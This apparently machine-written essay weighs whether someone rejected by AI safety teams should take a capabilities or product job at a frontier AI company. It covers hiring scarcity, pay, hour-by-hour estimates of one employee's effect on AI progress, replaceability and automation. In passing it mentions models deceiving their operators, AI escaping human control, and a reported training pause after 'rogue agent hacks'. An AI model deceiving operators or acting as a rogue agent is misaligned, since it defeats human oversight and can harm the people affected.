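# Taking a non-safety job at a frontier AI company when no safety job is available

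## The jobs in question and why people take them as a fallback

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs some people to reduce the severe risks of advanced AI, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, and many more to make the models more capable and sell them. The field that works on these risks, AI safety, now trains newcomers faster than it creates jobs for them.

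Someone facing this choice might have finished a computer science degree, taken a course in AI safety and spent three months on a supervised research project. They apply to the safety teams of the large companies and to a dozen non-profits, and all reject them. One of the companies then offers them a different job, such as improving the training of its next model or selling the current one to banks. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, mentions companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles during hiring.

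People who take one of these jobs as a fallback, because no safety job is available, usually mean to move to safety work later. In the meantime they expect to learn how the strongest models are built, meet the people who build them, and earn a great deal. The main worry is that their work brings very powerful AI closer before anyone knows how to make it safe.

### What the jobs involve

Companies build a model in stages and divide the technical jobs by stage. In pretraining, a neural network processes huge amounts of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. A pretraining researcher spends much of the week on small experiments, each testing a change to the network's design, the mix of data or the rule that adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The researcher then estimates whether any gain will hold at a much larger scale. During a big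 training run, someone on the team watches the prediction error and looks for the cause when it jumps.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into an assistant or an agent. Staff collect examples of good answers, write tasks whose results a program can check, train the model on both, and read transcripts to find where it still fails. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together, replace failing machines, and rewrite low-level code so that each answer costs less to produce. Most jobs in these three areas are capabilities roles, meaning research or engineering jobs whose main effect is to make models more powerful or cheaper to train and run.

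Product roles turn models into things people buy. Engineers and designers build the apps and programming interfaces, marketers promote them, and salespeople negotiate contracts with corporate customers. Business staff raise money, hire, and run the offices. 80,000 Hours groups all of these with the capabilities roles, as jobs that mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI progress.

The main purpose of a safety role is to reduce severe risks. An alignment researcher, who tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, might spend a week building a test that gives a model an incentive to deceive its operator. An evaluator tests whether a new model could help an amateur work with a dangerous pathogen. Policy staff write the conditions a model must meet before release. Security counts as safety work when it protects model weights from theft, which involves restricting access to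 them, staging mock break-ins and investigating alarms. A job title does not always show how much a role contributes to safety. For example, an operations manager who works only for a safety team does more for safety than the title suggests.

In all the technical jobs, people write less code by hand than they used to. In late 2025, MATS, a research fellowship that trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. In those interviews, some teams at frontier companies reported that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Engineers increasingly give whole features to AI agents and review the results.

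### Where safety and capabilities work overlap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of work that belongs on both sides. People read two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The company then adjusts the language model until its answers earn higher scores. The procedure is the same whatever people reward. If they prefer answers that refuse to help with a nerve agent, the model becomes safer. If they prefer code that runs, it becomes more valuable, and a post-training team will normally want both.

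Researchers intended RLHF as safety work, but it also turned erratic text predictors into products that drew money and talent into the field. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd concluded from this history that "all safety work is capabilities work". Kidd was evenly split on whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thought that somebody else would soon have developed it. One of the eleven specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* argues that aligning a language model makes it more useful but does not give the underlying model a much better understanding of the world, which many researchers regard as a key driver of the danger. On that view, post-training for alignment is a different kind of work from making pretraining more efficient, even if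 both raise revenue.

A newer case is the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. Kidd says the goal is a system that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, replied that this sounds uncomfortably close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The objection is a serious one for anyone considering a particular job, because an engineer who makes models better at running machine-learning experiments has little control over which experiments the company runs with them.

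The third example comes from the companies' own safety work. The MATS interviews distinguish safety research, which tries out new ideas, from implementation, which puts them into the models that customers use. An implementer has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, factual accuracy or following instructions. This takes years of software experience, and companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Taking a non-safety job as a fallback makes some sense here, because an outsider with a fellowship may have less chance of getting this kind of safety job than an engineer already working on the company's products.

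The distinction between capabilities and safety is useful for many of the offers people receive. Cutting the cost of pretraining by a third is capabilities work, selling subscriptions is product work, and guarding the model weights is safety work. Another of the anonymous specialists concludes that the distinction is so fuzzy that it is often of no use, which goes too far for jobs like these. The categories overlap most in post-training, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). An applicant for a job in one of those areas learns more from asking what the manager will count as success than from the name of the team.

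### How scarce safety jobs are

The best numbers on competition come from the training programmes, which have become the usual way into technical safety research. MATS pairs about 120 fellows in each cohort with about 100 mentors. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, one for every 17 or 18 applicants, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Most rejections came before any mentor reviewed an application. A scoring step, which used a language model to grade research, technical and soft skills, removed 1,187 people. About one in six of the 804 who passed it received an offer.

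Other programmes are harder still to enter. Kidd put the acceptance rate of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which funds outside researchers to work on safety questions, at around 2%. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what was known about hiring in the field that spring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. SPAR, a part-time programme, is less selective. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two of its projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five.

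A fellowship is only a step towards a job. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026, while *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised openings at eight safety organisations. Far more of these had explicitly senior titles than were marked as open to beginners. Only 11 gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Żurek's covers the whole field for a year, while the snapshot covers eight employers at a single moment and omits the many jobs that are never publicly listed. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, estimates that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement, which overlaps heavily with AI safety, are made without a public listing.

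Large numbers of applicants per vacancy are weak evidence that AI safety jobs are unusually competitive. Żurek says, based on anecdote, that many generalist openings in AI safety attract hundreds of applicants. But Axios (2026) reports roughly 291 applications per hire for employers in general, up from about 100 in early 2021, so hundreds of applicants is now ordinary. Comparable counts for research jobs at safety employers do not appear to be public.

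The reason for the rejections sets the field apart. Safety organisations have money to hire and, by their own account, trouble hiring. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, was doubling. The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed lack senior researchers with time to supervise beginners, so they choose people who can work alone from the first day. They rely above all on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. An able applicant without such a reference can therefore be rejected everywhere for much the same reason.

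Competition for safety jobs is probably increasing. Kidd cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. If those applications track the number of people who want safety work, the number of job seekers per existing job rises by 12% to 36% a year.

Data on where people trained in AI safety end up is incomplete. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80% were still in AI safety. When asked how many had taken non-safety jobs at frontier companies, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team. That estimate could easily be off by half, because Clay judged by eye who counted as working in safety and saw only alumni who list their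 fellowship on LinkedIn.

Nobody appears to have published the fuller breakdown by company and type of role (safety, capabilities or product), although a commenter asked Clay for it. More than 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic's fellows joined the company full-time, but that figure covers every kind of job there. A MATS alumni survey has categories for "frontier lab" and "AI safety org", but in some cohorts nearly everyone is counted under both, so the survey can't be used to separate the two. All of these figures also leave out people the programmes rejected, who are the most likely to need a fallback.

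### What the jobs pay

Kidd says frontier companies pay their safety staff at the same rates as everyone else, so choosing safety over capabilities within a company doesn't mean a lower salary. Non-profits pay much less, though some have closed part of the gap. METR, which measures what AI models can do, competes with the companies for the same people.

| Job | Yearly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineer at a frontier AI company | about $350,000 | Kidd's estimate, The Cognitive Revolution |
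| Mid-level or senior safety staff at a frontier AI company | over $1 million | Kidd's guess, same interview |
| Machine-learning engineer on OpenAI's Integrity team, which works against misuse | $266,000–$555,000 plus equity | Advertised range, in Bennett (2026) |
| Agentic risk analyst at OpenAI | $288,000–$425,000 | Advertised range, in Bennett |
| Most roles at METR | upwards of $300,000 | Kidd's estimate |
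| Research scientist at FAR AI | $100,000–$170,000 | Kidd's estimate, possibly out of date |

Kidd was speaking from memory and without private data, and Bennett writes for a recruitment firm, so the table is reliable only for orders of magnitude. By these figures, a beginner who takes a capabilities job instead of a post at FAR AI earns $180,000 to $250,000 more a year. The difference is larger if the alternative is another fellowship. MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, plus housing and meals, for twelve weeks in summer 2027.

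### What the offer should be compared with

A person with such an offer in hand has to compare it with what they would really do if they declined. The safety job they wanted enters that comparison only as a chance. Let p be the probability that more searching, for as long as their savings allow, ends in a safety role. Then

value of declining = p × (value of that safety role) + (1 − p) × (value of the best other work).

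It is easy to overestimate p by treating applications as independent. Ten independent applications with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one success, but in practice the missing reference or thin publication record that led to the first rejection will also count against the tenth application. The SPAR figures may reflect this, since people who applied to two or three times as many projects raised their chances by only about half.

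The best alternative may not be a safety job either. It could be a post in a government institute or a university group, a second fellowship (11% of the alumni in Clay's data did one), a job at a company that builds on existing models without advancing them, or ordinary software engineering while writing a paper in the evenings to strengthen the next application. One of the specialists whom 80,000 Hours consulted expected that people who take a capabilities role could fairly often shift it towards safety projects by asking.

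The person has to decide whether this job, on this team and at this company, would do more over their career to reduce severe risks from AI than their best available alternative, and whether the work is morally acceptable at all.

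## How much one employee adds to the pace of AI progress

The usual objection to taking a capabilities or product role is that the work brings forward the date at which somebody builds very powerful AI. For this to count against a particular offer, three things have to be true:

1. The job speeds up AI progress.
2. One person's share of the speed-up is large enough to matter.
3. Nobody else would have supplied that share if the person had declined.

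Most jobs at frontier AI companies speed up AI progress, some far more than others. It is harder to say how large one employee's share is and who would do the work instead. The speedup is harmful only if faster progress is harmful, which is a separate question.

### Which jobs add most

80,000 Hours' guide, as revised in August 2024, ranked kinds of technical work by how much they speed up AI progress. It put scaling first, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Work on better network designs, algorithms and data ranked second. Fine-tuning and building applications ranked last because the next generation of models depends less on them.

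One of the specialists whom 80,000 Hours surveyed instead asks whether the work removes an obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The largest category of what the specialist calls "AGI-bottleneck" work is anything that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, such as new network designs, less precise but faster arithmetic, and better hardware. By this test, an engineer who tunes code to the quirks of this year's chips adds less than a teammate who finds a better training method, because the tuning gives others less to build on. A researcher whose project closely resembles work under way elsewhere also adds less.

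The 2024 ranking may put post-training too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly companies learn to do more with the same chips. In pretraining, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year, which is a threefold improvement. For all stages of training together, Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold improvement a year, and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimates a tenfold one. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total gain if the lower estimate is right, and less than half if the higher one is. Someone with an offer from a post-training team therefore can't assume that the work matters less than pretraining.

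Some non-technical jobs are also among those that speed up AI progress most. Another surveyed specialist singles out raising money for a company and creating hype around its results. These jobs are usually senior, and they have this effect by increasing what companies can spend.

### How product work pays for computing power

Product engineers and salespeople affect progress mostly through money. A better product brings in revenue and reassures investors. The company spends part of the money on chips, which it uses for experiments and larger training runs. The experiments and training runs lead to better models, which bring in more revenue.

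Cunningham and colleagues describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before. Multiplying these gives the elasticity of the whole chain. For example, if 1% more revenue adds 0.5% to a company's spending on chips, and 1% more spending on chips adds 0.4% to its rate of progress, then 1% more revenue adds 0.2% to its rate of progress.

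It is hard to measure how much extra revenue increases a company's chip purchases. Revenue at these companies has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still pay for much of what they spend. A new contract therefore matters partly because it is evidence of future profits. Cunningham and colleagues say nobody has measured well how better models affect companies' financing. They also expect these economic loops to work more slowly than direct improvements to algorithms. When chips are scarce, a purchase by one company may leave fewer for its rivals, so the industry gains less than the buyer does.

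### An estimate in hours

For a research job, a short calculation gives a rough size. Let the rate of progress be proportional to L^a, where L is the number of equally productive researchers and a is the elasticity of progress with respect to research labour. One more researcher multiplies the rate by

(1 + 1/L)^a ≈ 1 + a/L.

If a = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 41%. If there are also 2,000 researchers (L = 2,000), one more speeds it up by 0.5/2,000, or 0.025%. A year has 8,760 hours, so a year of that person's work brings AI forward by about 2.2 hours.

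The figure of 2,000 researchers is an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but they don't give a count of researchers. With 10,000 researchers, the two hours become 26 minutes. If one company employs all 2,000, the two hours apply to that company's models, and the date for the industry moves by less unless the company is in the lead or its rivals copy its advances.

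The evidence about a is slightly better. A company that divides its budget well gets as much research from the last dollar it spends on staff as from the last dollar it spends on chips, so a, the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour, equals labour's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Setting a = 1/3 gives an hour and a half.

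Even that may be too high. Researchers sometimes try the same idea as one another, so a 1% increase in research effort probably adds less than 1% to the rate of discovery. Researchers also mainly improve efficiency, which is only part of progress. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year and pretraining efficiency threefold, so efficiency accounts for roughly two-fifths of their combined growth, measured in logarithms. If research labour affects only efficiency, a falls to about 0.14 and the head start to 37 minutes. For an average researcher, two hours is more likely too high than too low.

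An early gain doesn't compound when measured in time, even though better models help to build still better ones. If the pace of research depends only on how advanced AI already is, one person's extra work that saves two hours now makes each later milestone arrive two hours sooner, however fast progress becomes. If the pace instead rises every year because companies add people and chips however advanced AI is, the head start shrinks. For example, if research effort triples each year, then in two years the industry will do in about 15 minutes what takes it two hours today.

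Another specialist surveyed by 80,000 Hours made a simpler estimate. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the total by 1/6,000. If progress rose in proportion, a year's work would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half. This agrees with the a/L estimate partly by luck, because the calculation has two errors that work in opposite directions. Many of those authors were doing academic work with little bearing on frontier models, so dividing by 6,000 understates the effect of someone joining a pretraining team. The calculation also ignores diminishing returns, which overstates the effect.

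Two hours is easier to judge as lost working time. Suppose 1,000 people around the world work on severe risks from AI. If powerful AI arrives 0.025% of a year sooner, or about two hours, each of them loses that much working time, which adds up to a quarter of a person-year. The loss would be larger if the safety field were larger. One of the specialists thinks that speeding up capabilities is bad, but that a single engineer's effect is usually small and not hard to outweigh. The arithmetic supports the claim that the effect is small for an average researcher.

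A product role, such as sales, can add about as much to the pace of AI progress as an ordinary research job. Suppose a salesperson brings in $5 million a year that the company would not otherwise have earned, and the company spends half of it on chips. If the existing chip budget is $10 billion, that raises it by 0.025%. If progress responds to chips with an elasticity of 0.5, the year's work brings AI forward by about an hour. These figures are invented, and the result changes in proportion to each of them.

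### Unequal talent and scarce chips

Researchers differ greatly in productivity. One of the surveyed specialists describes a small field in which the top researchers and engineers are each responsible for large amounts of total progress. Standard growth models add up research labour into a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible.

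The estimate can allow for this by replacing 1/L with the person's share of all research output. If 100 of the 2,000 researchers produce half the output, each of those 100 brings AI forward by about 22 hours a year, and each of the other 1,900 by a little over one hour.

Rare discoveries could matter even more. Another specialist considers someone whose insight would bring AGI forward by six months. A 1-in-2,000 chance of such an insight each year adds an average of 2.2 hours to the speedup, which doubles the original estimate. The specialist adds that the person would have some discretion over whether to tell their employer about it.

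Most people who take a capabilities job as a fallback are early in their careers, so the figure for the 1,900 is a natural starting point. But rejection by safety teams is only weak evidence of low ability, so an applicant who has produced unusually strong research should use a higher number.

The other large uncertainty is whether people or chips limit research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much the ratio of chips to staff changes when staff become more expensive relative to chips. If σ is above 1, companies can readily substitute chips and people for each other. If it is close to 0, they need the two in nearly fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve almost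 nothing.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the version that measured research computing directly, σ was 2.58. The other version measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because larger models need larger experiments. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Their data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include product and operations staff. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. The number of possible experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so the assumption holds that number constant for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You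 that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how the companies use their chips.

If chips are the main limit, *a* could be far below 0.5. It is unlikely to be zero for someone with an offer, since the company presumably expects to have enough chips for them to use. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

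| Assumption | Head start from one year's work |
|---|---|
| a = 0.5, 2,000 equal researchers | 2.2 hours |
| a = 0.5, 10,000 equal researchers | 26 minutes |
| a = 1/3, labour's estimated share of costs | 1.5 hours |
| a = 0.1, chips are the main limit | 26 minutes |
| a = 0.5, one of 100 researchers who produce half the output | 22 hours |
| a = 0.5, one of the other 1,900 | 1.2 hours |

### Whether someone else would do the work

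All these figures compare a world with one more researcher to a world with one fewer. But when someone declines a job, the company may hire another applicant. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) argues that only the difference between the two people counts. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the worker's real contribution is one life a week.

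The same reasoning applies to harmful work. MacAskill imagines an altruist who takes an engineering job at a petrochemical company to donate the salary. If she declined, someone else would do the job, so she makes climate change worse only if she causes more emissions than that person would have. She might cause less, because she cares about emissions and the typical petroleum engineer does not. The argument implies that if an altruist turned down a job at a frontier AI company, the next applicant would build much the same model and worry less about its dangers.

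In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours criticises this use of the idea, which it had helped to popularise. Companies often leave a skilled job unfilled when they can't find a suitable substitute. The person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, perhaps by a wide margin, and the runner-up goes to work somewhere else. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability makes a job's true effect smaller than its apparent effect by an unknown amount, and that a very harmful job would still do a great deal of harm if its effect were halved.

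The effect of taking the job depends heavily on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose a company has one opening, and the runner-up would do 90% as much as the person with the offer. Accepting adds a tenth of a researcher to that company, which speeds up AI progress by about 13 minutes a year on the original estimate. If the runner-up leaves for a bank, that figure holds. If a rival company creates an extra job for them, the industry gains a whole researcher, and the full two hours apply. If they join a safety team that would otherwise have been one person short, accepting the capabilities job also helps staff safety work.

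Nobody can trace such a chain for a particular offer, but economics gives an average. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs of a given type come into being when one more person looks for one. The newcomer pushes wages down very slightly. At the lower wage, employers create some jobs and some other workers leave for different fields. Let e_d be the elasticity of labour demand (how strongly employers respond to wages) and e_s the elasticity of labour supply (how strongly workers do). If wages fall by x%, employers create jobs in proportion to e_d × x, and workers leave in proportion to e_s × x. Together these have to make room for one person, so

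net added labour = e_d / (e_d + e_s).

The result lies between 0 and 1. If the two elasticities are equal, each newcomer adds half a worker. If the number of places is fixed, as in some medical training, e_d is zero and the newcomer adds no workers. In very specialised hiring, where employers can't find enough people who meet their standard, the result is close to 1.

Frontier AI companies may be near that upper end for research jobs. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes firms that hire everyone who is good enough, so accepting a job there doesn't take it from anyone else. 80,000 Hours thinks talent is a substantial bottleneck for frontier companies too, because they pay high salaries and hire quickly, and says the replaceability argument isn't "that strong". Hundreds of people apply for each opening, but talent could still be a bottleneck because most of them may fall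 below the standard.

Even these firms probably add less than one worker per hire, for a reason given in a reply in the comments on Kuhn's post. As more good people enter a field, the value of another one falls and employers raise their standard, so someone who would have been hired no longer is. In the same comments, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs per entrant. With the original two-hour estimate, that gives a net effect of between 26 minutes and an hour and three-quarters for each year of work.

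There appears to be no published estimate of e_d or e_s for frontier AI research, so choosing a value within that range requires judgement. Salespeople and general software engineers can move easily between industries, so their supply is elastic and each newcomer is more replaceable. If e_s is three times e_d, for example, a newcomer adds a quarter of a worker. Few people can do frontier pretraining research, so a newcomer there probably adds more than half a worker. If a company needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions and can't get more chips, however, it won't create many jobs when wages fall, so a person who declines a job there is easier to replace.

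The remaining claim, that a replacement would care less about safety, is probably true of the average applicant, but it has little to do with speed. A safety-minded employee slows the company down only by working less well than the replacement would. Someone who hopes to earn a good reputation and move to a safety team has good reason to work hard, and the company chose them because it expected them to be good at the job. Their concern for safety might do some good through what they say, notice or refuse to do, but any such benefit has to be weighed against how much their work speeds up AI progress. The hiring formula can't be used to decide whether it is morally acceptable to do harmful work because somebody else would have done it.

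### What happens when AI does the research

So far the estimates have treated research labour as human. During 2026 this became much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gathered reports from the companies and from METR:

- In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- In April, Anthropic's researchers put their own gain from Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, at about fourfold.
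- The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures overstate the gain in research. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. An engineer can also add eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries. There is clearly some gain, though, which raises the question of whether adding one more person now matters more or less than it did before.

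Tadepalli's model helps answer how much one employee adds to the pace of AI progress. In the model, research consists of many tasks, all necessary, so abundant work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. AI can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. As AI's share grows, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck. Once AI can do nearly everything, the bottleneck disappears and a person is one more worker alongside the machines.

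The table below applies Tadepalli's formula to a company whose AI systems can supply ten times as much labour as its human researchers. It uses the elasticity of substitution from Tadepalli's calibration, 0.61, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The last column starts from the two-hour estimate as the figure for research without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Total research, compared with no AI | Research added by one more person, compared with no AI | Head start from one year's work |
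|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2.2 hours |
| 50% | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 hours |
| 80% | 9.9 | 3.1 | 41 minutes |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 12 minutes |

When AI can do half the tasks, one more person adds 3.5 times as much research as before. But total research has grown even more, so the person's share of it is smaller and the head start in hours falls slightly. As AI takes over most of the remaining tasks, the head start falls steeply. Automation therefore reduces how far one researcher moves the date, although each hour of head start contains more progress than before. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and accounting for them could make the human share even smaller.

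The self-reported gains of 1.4 to 4 times would place the companies between the first two rows, where an average researcher's effect on the date has barely changed. That may soon change. According to Tadepalli, METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled every four to seven months. AI may take over research judgement too. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

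Automation will probably reduce a beginner's effect on the pace of progress before it reduces a senior researcher's. AI is best at well-defined work with results that are easy to check, which is the work companies used to give new engineers. In the companies' own tests, models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still fail at most complex debugging. A company that can't find a junior engineer can also run more AI agents, so the engineer is easier to replace than the hiring formula suggests.

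The main exception is an engineer who makes AI better at research, who adds more than one person's labour because the improvement applies to every copy of the model that the company runs. How much more depends on whether AI-driven research can keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing models, to raise research productivity by 15%. The reported gains since early 2025 imply at most about 9%, though the figure seems to be rising. Using different data, Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Since the odds are close to even, a job automating AI research belongs near the top of the ranking, alongside pretraining, even if the company describes it as building internal tools.

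## Whether faster progress is harmful, and whether that depends on the company

If one employee brings very powerful AI forward, whether by two hours or twenty, that counts against the job only if the world is worse off for getting it sooner. The main reason to think so is that safety work takes time, and adding people can't speed up all of it. Others answer that delay would make later progress more abrupt, or that researchers need stronger models before they can learn much. Someone who thinks faster progress is generally harmful may still make an exception for the most careful company, because a worse developer might otherwise build very powerful AI first.

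### Work that takes years in sequence

Some safety work goes faster with more people. Ten readers can check a thousand transcripts in about a tenth of the time one would need. Other safety work must be done in sequence. Researchers train a model, find that it misbehaves in an unexpected way, work out why, and train another model to see whether their fix lasts. More staff may shorten each step, but they can't study the second model until it has been trained.

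One of the specialists whom 80,000 Hours surveyed gives an example with numbers. Suppose that once AGI exists, humanity has five years before somebody destroys the world with it. Suppose also that one problem in making AI safe takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. Researchers then complete a twentieth of the work in each year before AGI and a tenth in each year after it. If AGI is T years away, they finish in time only if

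T/20 + 5/10 ≥ 1,

so T must be at least 10. Having an AGI doubles their speed, but five years at that speed covers only half the problem, and they need to have solved the other half already. If AGI arrives after nine years, a twentieth of the problem is still unsolved when time runs out.

On this view, people who want to wait for stronger models before doing the real safety work are using up time that nobody can replace. That changes how to estimate the harm of a capabilities job. If the job speeds up AI progress by two hours, one extra safety researcher could make up the lost working time in about three months. But if the work has to happen in sequence, hiring doesn't make up the loss, and the harm depends on the chance that those two hours decide the outcome. For someone who thinks the time needed could fall anywhere in a 20-year range, that chance is about 1 in 80,000 for each year in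 the job. This would be negligible for most harms, but not for human extinction. By the same reasoning, speeding up the slowest part of the safety work by two hours would cancel out this risk.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the five years begin when AGI arrives. Disaster might instead be due in 15 years whatever the leading companies do, because a reckless developer will have caught up by then. In that case, getting AGI after nine years would give researchers six years with it, and they would finish with time to spare. Speed helps if it gives people longer to study very powerful AI before it becomes dangerous, and it hurts if it also brings the danger forward. Most capabilities work at a frontier company probably brings the danger forward, because rivals learn from the company's advances and respond to its products.

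The specialist admits that few people can tell which parts of the research have to happen in sequence. Examples from politics are clearer. A legislature has to write a law before a regulator can enforce it, and governments have to negotiate a treaty before anyone can check compliance.

People who agree that time is short disagree about how much more is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Small delays matter more if Amodei is right. If the extra time needed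 is at most two years, a two-hour delay is ten times as likely to be decisive as it would be if the range were 20 years. If Lifland is right, only a long international slowdown would be enough, and a delay of an hour or two would hardly change the odds.

### The arguments for going faster

The overhang argument starts from the gap between what developers spend on computing power and what they could spend. Suppose a company trains its models for $10 million when investors would give it $10 billion. One impressive result could lead it to spend a thousand times as much within a couple of years, and its models would improve faster than anyone could prepare for. If it were already spending $5 billion, it could only double its spending before reaching the same limit. Another specialist in the same survey therefore thinks that spending more now could slow the growth of spending around the time of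 AGI. The world would then have longer with models just short of AGI, which would draw attention to the risks, make safety research easier and give institutions time to adapt.

This argument was stronger when companies spent little. The computing power used for training has since multiplied, and investors already pay for much of it. If companies now spend most of what they can raise, one more employee can't do much to narrow the gap between the two. The specialist also pointed out that higher spending usually comes with research that removes obstacles to AGI, and that the safety field grows at least partly on its own. At the growth rate Ryan Kidd cites, a year's delay would mean a quarter more people working on safety.

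A pause could open the gap again. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. If the supply of computing power kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a four-week pause would leave about 12% more of it for the next training run, and a two-year pause about 20 times as much. The second figure is probably too high, since investors would buy fewer chips for companies that weren't allowed to use them. The potential buildup is still a good reason for any long pause to cover chips as well as training. It is a weak reason to take a job, because a company doesn't leave its chips idle when someone declines its offer.

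The overhang argument counts against jobs that automate AI research. It appeals only because it keeps progress gradual, and automating more of the research makes progress more abrupt. Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

The claim that safety research needs strong models is partly true, but it too had more force a few years ago. Researchers can't test whether AI helps people judge other AI systems until the AI is good enough to be useful, and they can't experiment on deception with a model that can't deceive. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 for this reason, and compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now describes current models as an almost endless source of insight and wants companies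 to slow down to make use of it. Researchers already have more to study in current models than they have time for, though future models may well have dangerous traits that today's lack, and researchers will have to study those too.

A third specialist mentions that if AGI comes sooner, fewer developers will be building it at the critical moment. That advantage is mostly gone, because there are already several developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies in the United States, China and Europe.

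In 2026, the case that faster progress is harmful is stronger than the case that it helps, and the companies partly agree. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced rivals in several countries stopping too, and none has committed to going first.

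### Helping the most careful company

The usual justification for continuing to build frontier AI is that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will lead. Anthropic has made this case more fully than anyone. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends largely on how companies build AI: what safeguards they add, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well can also change what its rivals do, by publishing safety methods they can adopt and attracting staff they want. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in that practice.

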